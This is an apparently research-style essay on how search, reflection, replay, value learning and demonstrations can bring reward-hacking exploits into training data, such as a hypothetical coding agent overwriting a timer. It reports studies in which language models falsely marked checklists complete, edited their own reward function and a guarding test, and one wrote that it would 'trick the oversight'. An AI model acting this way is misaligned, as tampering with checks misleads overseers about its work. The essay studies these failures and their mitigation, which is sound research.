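With AlphaZero's 800 simulations, a move needs a prior of about 1.5% to be tried even once. The search never visits a move with a lower prior, so that move's training target is zero. Training the policy to imitate the search then lowers the move's prior further, so the next search is even less likely to try it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, notes that this kind of search converges to the optimal policy in the limit. The last row of the table gives an idea of how far away that limit can be.

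Suppose the search tries the exploit at simulation 100 and immediately scores it at 1. The exploit then beats the ordinary move at every later step, so it receives about 700 of the 800 simulations and a training target of about 88%. One search can therefore take the exploit's probability from one in a million to nearly nine in ten, whereas best-of-$n$ selection can multiply it by at most $n$ in one round.

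A result in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) explains why the jump can be so large. The visit counts approximate the distribution $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,y),$$

which is the expected result minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) writes the weight as $\lambda=C/\sqrt N$, so the penalty fades as the search gets longer. The solution is

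$$y(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(a)}{u-Q(a)},$$

where $u$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. For 800 simulations and $C=1.25$, an exploit with a prior of one in a million and a known value of 1 gets 91% of the distribution when everything else is worth 0.5. If the search has never tried the exploit and still counts it as 0, it gets about eight in a hundred million.

The penalty hardly matters here because the direction of the KL divergence means that it heavily penalizes abandoning moves to which the prior gives high probability, but adds very little for adopting a move to which the prior gives almost none. The search is limited because it has no estimate for a move it has not tried. Lowering $c$ doesn't fix this. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), a very large $c$ leaves the policy close to its prior, and a $c$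 near zero makes the search pick the move with the highest estimated value. An untried exploit has a low estimate, so a greedy search would pass over it too.

### Noise at the root

AlphaZero addresses this problem by adding random noise. Before each training search, it mixes the prior at the root, the position it must choose a move from, with a random distribution over the legal moves. *BRExIt* (2022), which applies expert iteration to games against modelled opponents, gives the mixture as 75% prior and 25% noise. The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities. Silver and colleagues set its parameter to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. Smaller values concentrate the noise on fewer moves, which suits games with more legal moves.

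In any one search, most moves in Go therefore get practically no noise and a few get a lot. Under the assumptions of the table, a given move gets enough noise to cross the 1.5% threshold in a little over 1% of searches. That is often enough, since AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go. If the move is bad, the search drops it after a few visits and the noise has little effect on the training target. According to *BRExIt*, the effect of the noise fades over many hundreds of simulations. *BRExIt* left the noise out because its own searches had only 50 simulations, too few for this to happen.

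Anthony and colleagues needed no noise because their formula adds the prior bonus to a standard exploration term that doesn't depend on the prior. Their search tries every move at the root at least once, so the apprentice never completely ignores a move. This takes few simulations in Hex, where a 9×9 board has at most 81 moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 simulations to try each next token once.

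Exploits that take several unlikely steps are even harder to find. Noise at the root can make the search try the first step, but the simulations then continue with the network's ordinary priors. If the first step helps only when a second unlikely step follows, the simulations will usually return a poor result and the search will turn to other moves. This could be a serious obstacle for a program that has to find the timer, work out how the measurement uses it and then overwrite it, but much less of one if a single unusual move is enough.

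### Move 37

A famous example of a search overruling its prior is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo was the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaZero, and its move surprised the professionals watching. Envisioning's *Move 37* puts the move's probability at roughly one in ten thousand. Bailey reasons in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high estimated value to make up for that low probability.

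The figure is the policy network's estimate, learned from records of expert games, of how likely a human player would be to choose the move. It doesn't measure the move's quality or how likely the whole program was to play it. Because Envisioning's article is a secondary account, the number is best taken as an order of magnitude.

A behaviour with a probability of one in ten thousand is not very rare for on-policy training, since a run of 100,000 samples would contain about ten cases. Search has a different advantage, which is that it can compare the move with its alternatives in the same position thousands of times before choosing one. A policy gradient would get only a handful of samples of the move, each from a different game whose result also depends on a hundred or more other moves. Search therefore helps both with behaviour outside practical support and with behaviour inside it whose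 effect on the result is hard to isolate.

Go also has no gap between proxy and true reward, because the rules define winning. Move 37 was a good move, not an exploit, but search cannot distinguish good moves from exploits. If the scoring program had a bug that awarded the game to anyone who played a certain odd sequence, the same search would find that sequence, provided that the simulations reproduced the bug.

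### The planning objection

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, used cases like these to object to Turner's claim that reward is not what reinforcement learning agents optimise. He first argues that an agent with a model of its surroundings can plan without experience, because it can predict the result of an action it has never taken and choose the action based on that prediction. A person told that the cheese has moved goes straight to the new place, whereas an agent without a model has to go to the old place and fail a few times first. Branwen also argues that a tree search, given enough simulations, will choose moves that lead to an actual win and drop proxies such as capturing pieces whenever they stop helping.

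Turner restricts the claim to policy-gradient methods without a model, but Branwen's second point is that policy-gradient training can produce a policy that plans. His example is a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly changes its behavior.

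A network can be trained with REINFORCE on a task in which the rewarded lever sometimes switches, with the history of its own rewards as input. After a switch, the network pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets no reward, and changes to the other one, without any change to its parameters. REINFORCE has no model of the levers, but the policy it produced tracks which lever gives a reward and acts on that.

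Turner replies that the lesson of his essay extends beyond the model-free case. He accepts that a system is optimising reward if most of its optimisation comes from explicit search against an explicit reward. But he denies that this describes AlphaZero as a whole, because he thinks most of its optimisation happens in the learned networks. AlphaZero's design gives this view some support, since a simulation uses the real result only when it reaches the end of a game and otherwise relies on the network's estimate.

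The exploration argument depends only on whether the exploit reaches the training data, so how to describe AlphaZero matters less here. On that question Branwen is right in principle, because a planner can add an action to the data that the policy alone would not have sampled. In practice, the search has to try the action, which the table suggests may take a very long time, and its estimate of the result has to include the flaw in the reward. AlphaZero meets the second condition because it has the exact rules. A search that uses a learned model may not, if the model has only ever seen the timer working normally.

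The lever example affects a different premise. In that example, the policy does the planning itself, so the exploit appears in ordinary on-policy samples once the policy has evidence that it earns reward. Premise 2, that the exploit stays outside practical support for the whole run, can then fail without outside data or parameter updates.

### Reflection on a score

Language models get the same kind of evidence as Branwen's second network whenever their prompt includes earlier attempts and their scores. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is enough for a model to find exploits, using a procedure they call in-context reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and sees its reward. If the reward is below a threshold, the model is prompted to reflect on how it could do better, then tries again with its earlier attempts and reflections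 still in view. This sequence, called a rollout, ends when an attempt succeeds or the model runs out of attempts.

The tasks come, with small changes, from the Anthropic study in which Claude tampered with its reward in 8 of 33,000 trials. They form a ladder of five:

1. *Philosophical sycophancy*: agree with the user's stated view on a philosophical question.
2. *Tool-use flattery*: give bad poetry a decent rating.
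3. *Nudged rubric modification*: claim that a checklist is complete when it is not, although a note in the file warns that the user will check.
4. *Insubordinate rubric modification*: the same task without the note.
5. *Reward tampering*: edit the file that computes the model's own reward.

In the last task, the user asks how many training episodes the model has completed, and none of the files contain the answer. The model can still earn a high reward by changing the reward function, and it can escape detection by also editing a test that guards the function.

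On the fourth task, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, never cheated in 10,240 single attempts. With reflection, it cheated in 2% of 512 rollouts, or about ten. A rollout contains several attempts, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But even if every rollout had ten attempts, that would be about ten successes in 5,000 attempts, compared with none in 10,240. The larger gpt-4o cheated in 0.2% of single attempts and o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, in 1.1%. With reflection, models other than gpt-4o-mini cheated in up to 97% of rollouts. More capable models generally found the exploit more often and after fewer reflections, though the rates with reflection for o1-mini and o1-preview come from only 32 rollouts each.

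In this task, an honest report that the checklist is incomplete earns −1, and a claim that it is complete earns 1. A model that reports honestly and sees its low score can therefore infer that the opposite report would score higher. The model also learns from the system prompt that it is in reinforcement learning and where to find the code for its environment. A developer could show a model its scores without giving it this much information. The model can use whatever information it has to change its next attempt, whereas independent samples don't draw on earlier attempts.

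Reflection did not find everything. With fixed parameters, neither gpt-4o-mini nor gpt-4o ever tampered with the reward function, even after several attempts.

### Training on the reflective attempts

McKee-Reid and colleagues then used reflection to generate fine-tuning data. They trained gpt-4o-mini on the first four tasks in order, with one round of filtered self-training on each, and kept the fifth for testing. Each model generated the training data for the next task. In one version, the model had a single attempt per prompt. In the other, it had up to five, with reflection between them, and only the attempt that passed the threshold went into the training set. Both versions had the same output-token budget for each task, 2.2 million in total. They stopped a run if a task yielded fewer than ten training examples.

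They ran each version three times and got the following numbers of training examples.

| Task | Single attempts, runs 1 / 2 / 3 | With reflection, runs 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical sycophancy | 336 / 310 / 282 | 91 / 81 / 71 |
| Tool-use flattery | 20 / 10 / 59 | 70 / 56 / 35 |
| Nudged rubric modification | stopped / stopped / 19 | 12 / 45 / 5, then stopped |
| Insubordinate rubric modification | – / – / 342 | 78 / 144 / – |

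Reflection uses up tokens, so it produced fewer examples of sycophancy, which the model showed readily without it, but it helped with the rarer exploits. Two of the three single-attempt runs ended after the second task because the model could not produce enough examples for the third, while two of the three reflective runs completed all four tasks. In the one single-attempt run that got past the third task, the model produced 342 examples for the fourth, more than in either of the reflective runs that completed all four. Reflection therefore matters most for getting the first few examples, and after that, amplification matters more.

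The final test gave each model a single attempt per trial, without reflection. Tampering with the reward function appeared in two of the three runs trained with reflection and in none of the others. In one transcript, the model wrote that its change "will trick the oversight into giving me a higher score". In many other cases, the model's reasoning was less coherently deceptive. Sometimes it tried to be helpful by completing the missing checklist items, although the prompt stated that it was too late.

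The tampering was very rare, and three runs per method are too few to establish a difference. If the two methods were equally likely to lead to tampering, and two of the six runs showed it, both would be reflective runs one time in five. McKee-Reid and colleagues also used only one small model, with default training settings and a small budget. On all of their tasks the model had to cheat to get a high reward, so every example that passed the filter was an exploit. In ordinary training, most passing examples would be honest, and they would compete with the few exploits. McKee-Reid and colleagues point out that the Anthropic study also included a version that rewarded helpful, honest behaviour alongside the exploits, with qualitatively similar results.

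When the data generator explores better than the policy, premise 3 is the one that fails. In the reflective runs, the model wrote the exploits itself, but its successful attempts came from a context that contained an earlier failure and its score. Fine-tuning taught the model to behave the same way on a fresh prompt, where it would otherwise almost never have done so. The data were therefore off-policy relative to the model's behavior on a fresh prompt, even though the same model had produced them. Tree search similarly trains the network on a visit distribution that the network would not have sampled from.

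However, premise 3 cannot explain the tampering itself, because no run trained on a case of tampering and reflection alone had not produced one. Reflection produced milder exploits, and after training on those, the model generalised to tampering. The words "or behaviour like it" in premise 1 allow for this.

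## Can replay buffers and value learning reach actions never taken?

Off-policy reinforcement learning algorithms can get more out of a policy's past attempts in two ways. The simpler way is to store the attempts in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly, so that one rare success can be used in many updates. The other is to learn to estimate the reward that each action will lead to. These estimates cover every action, including ones that nobody has taken, so they can guide a policy towards behaviour that appears nowhere in its data.

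### Training repeatedly on one success

In the two-action bandit, sampling the exploit once raised its probability by only about a fifth, and it took a long time to be sampled again. If the algorithm stores the sample and trains on it repeatedly without reweighting, about 75 updates of the same step size raise the exploit's probability from one in a million to one half.

Replay speeds up the whole run by less than this suggests. The first exploit takes about a million draws on average, with or without a buffer. Each later one takes fewer draws because the probability has risen, so a purely on-policy learner needs about 5.5 million draws in total. Replay therefore makes learning about five times faster in this example, but it can't help if the exploit never turns up.

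Replay buffers date from the early 1990s and became standard with DQN, DeepMind's program for playing Atari games. DQN kept its last million *transitions*, each a record of one action, the situation before and after it, and the reward. It sampled them at random and used each about eight times. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul et al., 2015) favoured the transitions that would teach the agent most. It measured this by the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the value the agent had predicted and the value implied by the reward and the next situation.

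"Prioritized Experience Replay" tests a close relative of the rare exploit. The agent walks along a row of $n$ states, and in each one the correct action moves it forward and a wrong action ends the attempt. Only the far end gives a reward, so random behaviour succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, or about one in a million for 20 states. Prioritised replay learned the correct values with orders of magnitude fewer updates than random replay. But the buffer contained one rewarded transition from the start, so the experiment tested how quickly replay learns from a rare success and not whether the agent could find one. On Atari games, where the agent had to find the rewards itself, prioritised replay beat random replay on 41 of 49.

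In *self-imitation learning*, a related method, an agent imitates its own past decisions that turned out better than it expected. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) applies the method to language-model agents.

### Replay for language models

GRPO normally uses each response for one update and then discards it. If every response in a prompt's group fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. *ARPO* (2025), a method for training agents that operate graphical user interfaces, therefore keeps past successes for each task. When a whole group fails, it replaces one of the failures with a stored success.

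In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) reused successful answers from one training run in another. They trained a model for 400 steps, had it answer each question 64 times, and stored the answers that an automatic checker accepted. Then they restarted training from the original model, mixing two stored answers with 16 fresh ones for each question. The restarted model matched the first run's best score on AIME 2024, a competition maths exam, after 135 steps instead of 380. Adding stored failures did not help.

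Of these methods, this restart weakens premise 3 the most. The restarted model learns from an already trained policy, like the fresh copy in the training of Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, so it could pick up an exploit that the first run found and the checker accepted. This is an inference from the design, because Zhang and colleagues did not look for exploits.

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, store individual responses and favour those whose scores are furthest from their group's average, measured in standard deviations. In a group of 16 with one success, the success is 3.9 standard deviations above the average and each failure is 0.26 below it, so the success gets by far the highest priority. An exploit would also be a lone success the first time it worked on a task the model could not do honestly, and would get the same priority.

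| Method | Model | Test | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 38.2% | 39.9% |
| | | AIME 2025 | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| | | AMC 2023 | 77.0% | 82.2% |
| Yoo and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | average of five maths tests | 11.18% | 11.79% |
| | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | same | 15.86% | 16.46% |
| | Qwen3, 4 billion | same | 27.77% | 29.43% |

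These gains are modest, and Yoo and colleagues' largest gain is also the least certain, because accuracy at that model size varied across three training runs by more than the gain. Simpler forms of replay did worse than no replay at 4 billion parameters, by 0.8 and 1.8 points. Replay can hurt because a language model changes quickly during training, and its old responses soon stop resembling anything it would write. Yoo and colleagues therefore delete every response after ten training steps. Keeping responses for 60 steps lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 16.6% to 15.3%. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gradually lowers a stored attempt's priority as it ages.

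Deletion also limits how often a buffer can replay a single rare success. Yoo and colleagues draw one stored response for every two fresh ones, so a response gets half a replay on average, and a lone success perhaps one. The bandit needed 75. Zhang and colleagues keep their stored responses for the whole second run, so a success there could get much closer to that number.

### Importance weights

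There is a standard way to correct for training on data that the current policy would not have produced so often. Let $\mu(y)$ be the probability that training presents response $y$, and $\pi_\theta(y)$ the probability that the current policy writes it. The *importance weight* is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)$, and the algorithm multiplies each update by it. On average, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big],$$

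which is the on-policy gradient again, provided that $\mu$ gives some probability to everything that the policy might write.

In the bandit, suppose the buffer supplies the exploit in half of all updates, while the policy would choose it one time in a million. Its weight is then two in a million, and half of that is one in a million. The exploit gets the same average push as it would without a buffer, so replaying it has no advantage. Yoo and colleagues leave these weights out because they want to train on rare successes more often than the policy produces them, and the weights would cancel that.

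Prioritised replay uses a milder correction, which only compensates for uneven drawing from the buffer. A transition that the buffer draws with probability $P(i)$ from $N$ stored ones gets the weight

$$w_i=\left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the average update is the same as under random replay. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that the agent then learns more slowly from the transitions it replays most often. Schaul, Quan and colleagues start $\beta$ at 0.4 or 0.5 and raise it to 1 only at the end of training. If the buffer holds a million transitions and the exploit makes up half the draws, $\beta=1$ shrinks the exploit's updates to a millionth of the size of an ordinary transition's. With $\beta=0.4$, they shrink only to 0.4% of that size, so replay can still amplify the exploit strongly early in the run.

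Weights also become unstable for long responses, because the ratio between two policies' probabilities for a response is the product of the ratios for each token. If the new policy makes each token just 1% more likely, the ratio for a 1,000-token response is about 21,000. If it makes each token 1% less likely, the ratio is about 1/23,000. A few responses then dominate the average while most contribute almost nothing. Training systems usually weight each token separately instead, which is more stable but no longer recovers the on-policy gradient exactly.

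They also *clip* the ratio. In Yoo and colleagues' setup, a successful response stops pushing up a token's probability once that probability reaches 1.28 times its value when the model wrote the response. This limit applies to each token separately, so the increases multiply over a long response. Suppose an exploit consists of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half, which gives the whole exploit a probability of about one in a million. Replaying one stored copy can multiply every token's probability by 1.28, which makes the exploit about 140 times as likely, or one in 7,500. That is well inside the practical support of a run of 100,000 samples.

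Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, found that clipping matters more than importance weighting. When they removed the importance weights from a GRPO-style algorithm but kept the clipping, its performance on school maths problems hardly changed. Without clipping, training collapsed. Letting token probabilities triple before the clip took effect often sped up learning without making it less stable, except when all the data came from the initial model. That looser limit would never affect the 20-token exploit, because a probability of one half can only double.

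The same work casts doubt on the usual label for this family of algorithms. Researchers generally call group-relative REINFORCE on-policy because they derive it from the policy gradient theorem, which assumes fresh samples. Yao and colleagues derive the same update without that assumption:

1. They write down an objective that rewards high scores and penalises moving far from the current policy.
2. At the optimum of this objective, the scores of any two responses determine exactly how much the ratio of their probabilities must change.
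3. They define a loss that measures how far a given set of responses is from meeting this condition.
4. One gradient step on the loss, starting from the current policy, is the group-relative update.

None of these steps depends on where the responses came from, but the update can still miss the best policy. Yao and colleagues give a small example in which three actions have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the data. The average reward is 0.58. The update changes each action's logit by its share of the data times the difference between its reward and the average, which gives −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. The policy settles on the second-best action because the data contain more of it.

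The push on an action depends on its share of the data, not on how likely the policy is to choose it, so the second factor of $p$ that slowed the on-policy bandit disappears. An exploit that never appears in the data still gets no push. Replay therefore weakens premise 1, since a single sample can count many times, and also premise 3 when the stored data come from another policy. It does not affect the part of premise 2 that concerns the first discovery.

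### Joining two attempts into a third

Value learning can go further than this. *Q-learning* estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After each transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the estimate changes as follows, with $\alpha$ as the step size:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big).$$

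The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Using one estimate to update another in this way is called *bootstrapping*. The maximum runs over every action available in $s'$, including any the agent never took there when it recorded the data.

A coding agent that can tamper with a timer shows what this makes possible. Suppose that its buffer contains three attempts at two tasks:

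- On task A, it writes an honest solution and gets a reward of 0.6.
- On task A, it opens the timer's source file, closes it again and gets 0.
- On task B, it opens the same file, overwrites the timer and gets 1.

If the open file counts as the same state in both tasks and $\gamma$ is 0.9, Q-learning values overwriting the timer at 1 and closing the file at 0. Opening the file on task A is then worth 0.9 times the larger of the two, or 0.9, which beats the honest solution's 0.6. The agent will now open the file on task A and overwrite the timer, even though it has never overwritten the timer on that task. A policy gradient update on the same data would instead make opening the file on task A less likely, because the only attempt on task A that opened it scored 0.

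Every action here was in the data, and only the path was new. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) shows that tabular Q-learning on a fixed dataset can do no more than this. It finds the best behaviour in the environment that the recorded transitions describe. An action missing from the data keeps its initial value, so the agent prefers it only if that value happened to be high.

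The example also needs two attempts to pass through the same state. Board positions recur, but a language model's state is the whole text so far, and two attempts almost never share one. Any joining of attempts would have to come from the network giving similar states similar values. PPO and GRPO, the leading methods for training language models, also use whole-response rewards and take no maximum over untried actions, so this route to an exploit is mainly a concern for game-playing and robotic agents.

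### Actions that look good because nobody has tried them

Large problems need a neural network in place of a table, and the network produces an estimate for every action, recorded or not. Fujimoto and colleagues call the unrealistic values it gives to unfamiliar actions *extrapolation error*. These estimates can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum favors the ones that are too high. Suppose 100 untried actions are all worth 0.3, and the network's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate will be about 0.8 on average, which is more than the estimate for an action correctly valued at 0.6. Bootstrapping then passes the error back to the states that lead there.

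Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained agents with DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous movements, on three kinds of data: a varied record of a million steps, the stream of data from another agent training at the same time, and the record of a skilled agent. The agents that could not act for themselves did much worse than the agents that had collected the data. Even when the two agents trained at the same time, on identical data and with the same algorithm, there was a large gap in every trial. With the skilled agent's data, the learner soon chose actions that the skilled agent never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar shortfall on Atari games.

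An agent that can act in its environment can correct an overestimate by trying the action, getting a disappointing reward, and lowering the estimate, but without new data the overestimate stays. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation may even be a useful form of exploration for an agent that can act, because it sends the agent to places it knows little about.

The trial and error that corrects overestimates can also lead an agent to an exploit that it had no evidence for. If an untried action gets a high value estimate by accident and happens to be an exploit, trying it brings a high reward, which confirms the estimate. An agent trained on fixed data may also adopt an untried action because of an error in its value estimates, but the action may earn nothing under the proxy reward. Since the policy doesn't need to have sampled the action in either case, value learning falls outside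 premise 1 of the exploration argument, which covers only on-policy updates, and is one of the other sources that premise 3 rules out. The errors don't specifically favor exploits, though, and most overvalued actions will turn out to be useless.

Trying an action does not always correct its estimated value, either. Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?*, explain that correction works well in a bandit, where the agent compares its estimate directly with the reward. With bootstrapping, the agent compares its estimate with another estimate, which may also be wrong. In their example, a tree of seven states, the agent rarely visits the final states, so errors there persist and spread to the states it visits often. The network makes this worse by treating different states alike. Some learners also failed on tasks with sparse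 rewards even when the data contained every possible transition, so poor exploration did not cause those failures.

### Screening what the learner may use

An off-policy learner can choose which experience enters its buffer, so it can in principle try an exploit and decline to learn from it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a method that does this, which they call MCVL. It starts with a set of transitions that contain no hacking and uses them to train a model of the reward and a set of Q-values. It then handles each new transition as follows:

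1. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicts, it stores the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without it.
3. It estimates how well each copy would do, using the current reward model and Q-values, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. It stores the transition if the copy that learned from it does at least as well. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the attempt.

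The agent judges a possible change by its current values, before the change has altered them. Opryshko and colleagues tested this on four grid-based games and three simulated robots. In each, the agent could earn reward without doing the task.

| Task | How the agent can cheat |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | Keep pressing a tile that gives +5, which moves the box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | Take a forbidden shortcut that costs nothing when no supervisor is there |
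| Tomato Watering | Step on a bucket that makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Flip a switch that turns the penalty for rocks into a reward of +10 |
| Reacher | Hold the robot arm in one small region for 15 steps to get +50 |
| Ant | Hit the ground hard at speed to trigger a sensor fault that adds reward |
| HalfCheetah | Run with the front end very low to trigger a similar fault |

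Without MCVL, DDQN on the games and TD3 on the robots learned to exploit their training reward. With it, they ended up performing about as well on the real task as agents trained directly on the true reward in all seven cases, over ten runs each.

Much of the protection comes from the clean starting data. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the screening but kept using the reward model learned from those data, the agent still matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, however, it cheated and its real performance collapsed. Without clean data, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner. On Tomato Watering, MCVL worked only when the researchers gave it a simulator unaffected by the bucket.

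Comparing the agent before and after a single update of trial training did not reliably prevent cheating, because by the time one update changes the agent's behaviour, its value estimates already favour the exploit. The trials made training on the robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

In the Reacher task, an agent can discover an exploit by learning the intended behavior. Random movements almost never hold the arm still in the right place for 15 steps, so at the start the exploit is effectively outside practical support. But the target moves to a new position in each attempt and eventually lands inside the region that gives the bonus. An agent that has learned to hold its arm on the target then triggers the bonus. TD3 consistently discovered the exploit this way, which is a clear failure of premise 2. MCVL does not change how the agent explores, so its agents can also trigger the bonus this way,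 but it filtered out the resulting transitions.

The screening keeps out an exploit only if the reward model and Q-values rate it poorly. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of following the course. If the clean data already include rewards for those bonuses, the reward model will score them highly too, and the exploit will pass the screening.

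## What can demonstrations lead a policy to?

In the Reacher task, the agent triggered the unintended bonus only once it had learned to hold its arm on the target. Demonstrations can bring a policy to such places much sooner. A demonstration is a recorded attempt at a task by someone or something else, such as a person, a search program or another model. Developers use demonstrations in three ways:

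1. They train the policy by supervised learning to take the demonstrated actions. Researchers call this imitation learning or *behavioural cloning*.
2. They mix the demonstrations into the data that the policy collects for itself, much as a replay buffer mixes in old attempts.
3. They start the policy's attempts from situations that the demonstrator reached and let it act for itself from there.

The first two uses train the policy on the demonstrator's actions. If those include an exploit, premise 3 fails, because something other than on-policy training has put the exploit in the data. Restarting affects premise 3 less obviously, because it trains the policy only on its own actions, but the policy takes those actions in situations it would rarely or never have reached on its own. As in *ReST-RL*, behaviour that is very rare from the usual start may be common from a later point.

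### One recorded game of Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms full of traps to collect keys and diamonds. Reaching the first key means going down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jumping over a skull and climbing a third ladder. The chance of reaching it is the product of the chances of completing each of these five moves, and random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps.

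Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, avoided most of this search with one recorded game. Their method, which they developed at OpenAI, goes as follows:

1. Put the agent near the end of the recording and let it play on.
2. Train it with PPO on its own play, with the game score as the reward.
3. When at least 20% of attempts match the demonstrator's score from that point on, move the starting point slightly earlier.
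4. Continue until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

The algorithm replays a few of the recorded actions before each attempt to set up the agent's memory, but it never uses any recorded actions to compute the gradient.

Salimans and Chen first tried this on the row of states from the prioritised replay experiments, where only the far end gives a reward. With 20 states, random play takes about a million attempts to reach it. An agent that starts at the second-to-last state needs only one correct action, and moving the start back one state at a time adds a similarly small problem each time. The total number of steps grows with the square of the number of states, so 20 states take on the order of 400 steps.

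The same arithmetic applies to an exploit. Suppose that tampering with a timer takes three steps: opening the timer's file, finding the line that records the time, and overwriting it. Each step has a one in a hundred chance of happening once the previous one is done. From a fresh start, the policy completes all three about once in a million attempts. If it starts with the right line already on the screen, it succeeds about once in a hundred. After it has learned that step, starting one step earlier again takes about a hundred attempts, so the first successes at all three stages take about 300 in total. A recording with no tampering in it could supply all the starting points, for example if an engineer opened the file, looked at the line and closed the file again.

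On Montezuma's Revenge, the trained agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration. Much of its game mirrored the demonstration, but it picked up more diamonds. It also used a key that reappeared nearly nine minutes into the game, which the demonstrator had not done.

OpenAI's accounts of this key differ. The notes published with the code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), describe it as a flaw in the emulator, the software that imitates the Atari console. Salimans and Chen's later paper describes it as a feature of the game they hadn't known about, in which the key returns after enough time has passed. The agent may therefore have learned an obscure rule rather than an exploit. In either case, the recording supplied only starting states, and ordinary on-policy training found the behaviour from there. So a policy can learn exploits even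 when the demonstration contains none, because the restarts also give it a chance to find any flaw in the reward near the demonstrated states.

The result comes from one successful run, which according to OpenAI had to be restarted from a checkpoint halfway through. Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs, and some runs did not converge. Salimans and Chen could not find settings that worked for the full games of Gravitar and Pitfall. The policy was also fragile, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

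Agents that learned by imitation scored lower on the same game. One that learned to reach the states shown in YouTube videos scored 41,098, and one that mixed Q-learning with imitation of a demonstration scored 29,384. These comparisons are rough because the methods add different amounts of noise to the agent's actions.

### Imitation before reinforcement learning

Unlike restarts, which change where a policy begins, imitation changes what the policy tries from any starting point. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, tested how much this helps in Minecraft, an open-ended game in which players gather materials and make tools. Their agent used a mouse and keyboard, as people do, and acted 20 times per second. Collecting a log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so a policy that attacks half the time succeeds with probability $2^{-60}$, about one in $10^{18}$.

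The demonstrations were about 70,000 hours of online videos of people playing. The videos do not record which keys the players pressed, so Baker and colleagues trained a second network to infer them, using 1,962 hours of play by contractors whose keypresses they had recorded. Inferring a past action is easier than choosing the next one because the network is also given the frames that follow the action. The policy then learned to imitate the labelled videos. Imitation alone produced an agent that chopped trees and occasionally built a crafting table, but got no further.

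Baker and colleagues then trained agents by reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million ten-minute games, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The outcome depended on how the agents had been trained beforehand.

| Training before reinforcement learning | What the agent learned to obtain |
|---|---|
| None | Almost nothing; it never collected logs reliably |
| Imitation of the online videos | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but not smelted iron |
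| The same, then imitation of videos about starting a new game | Iron pickaxes in over 80% of games, diamonds in almost 20%, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

Human players with the same goal and time limit made a diamond pickaxe in 12% of games. Baker and colleagues think the second agent got stuck because the imitation policy was too unlikely to smelt iron, even with the materials in hand. In terms of premise 2, smelting lay outside the policy's practical support. The extra round of imitation used videos already in the first set. It made early skills such as collecting logs several times more common but produced no new behaviours by itself. Reinforcement learning could then complete the whole sequence.

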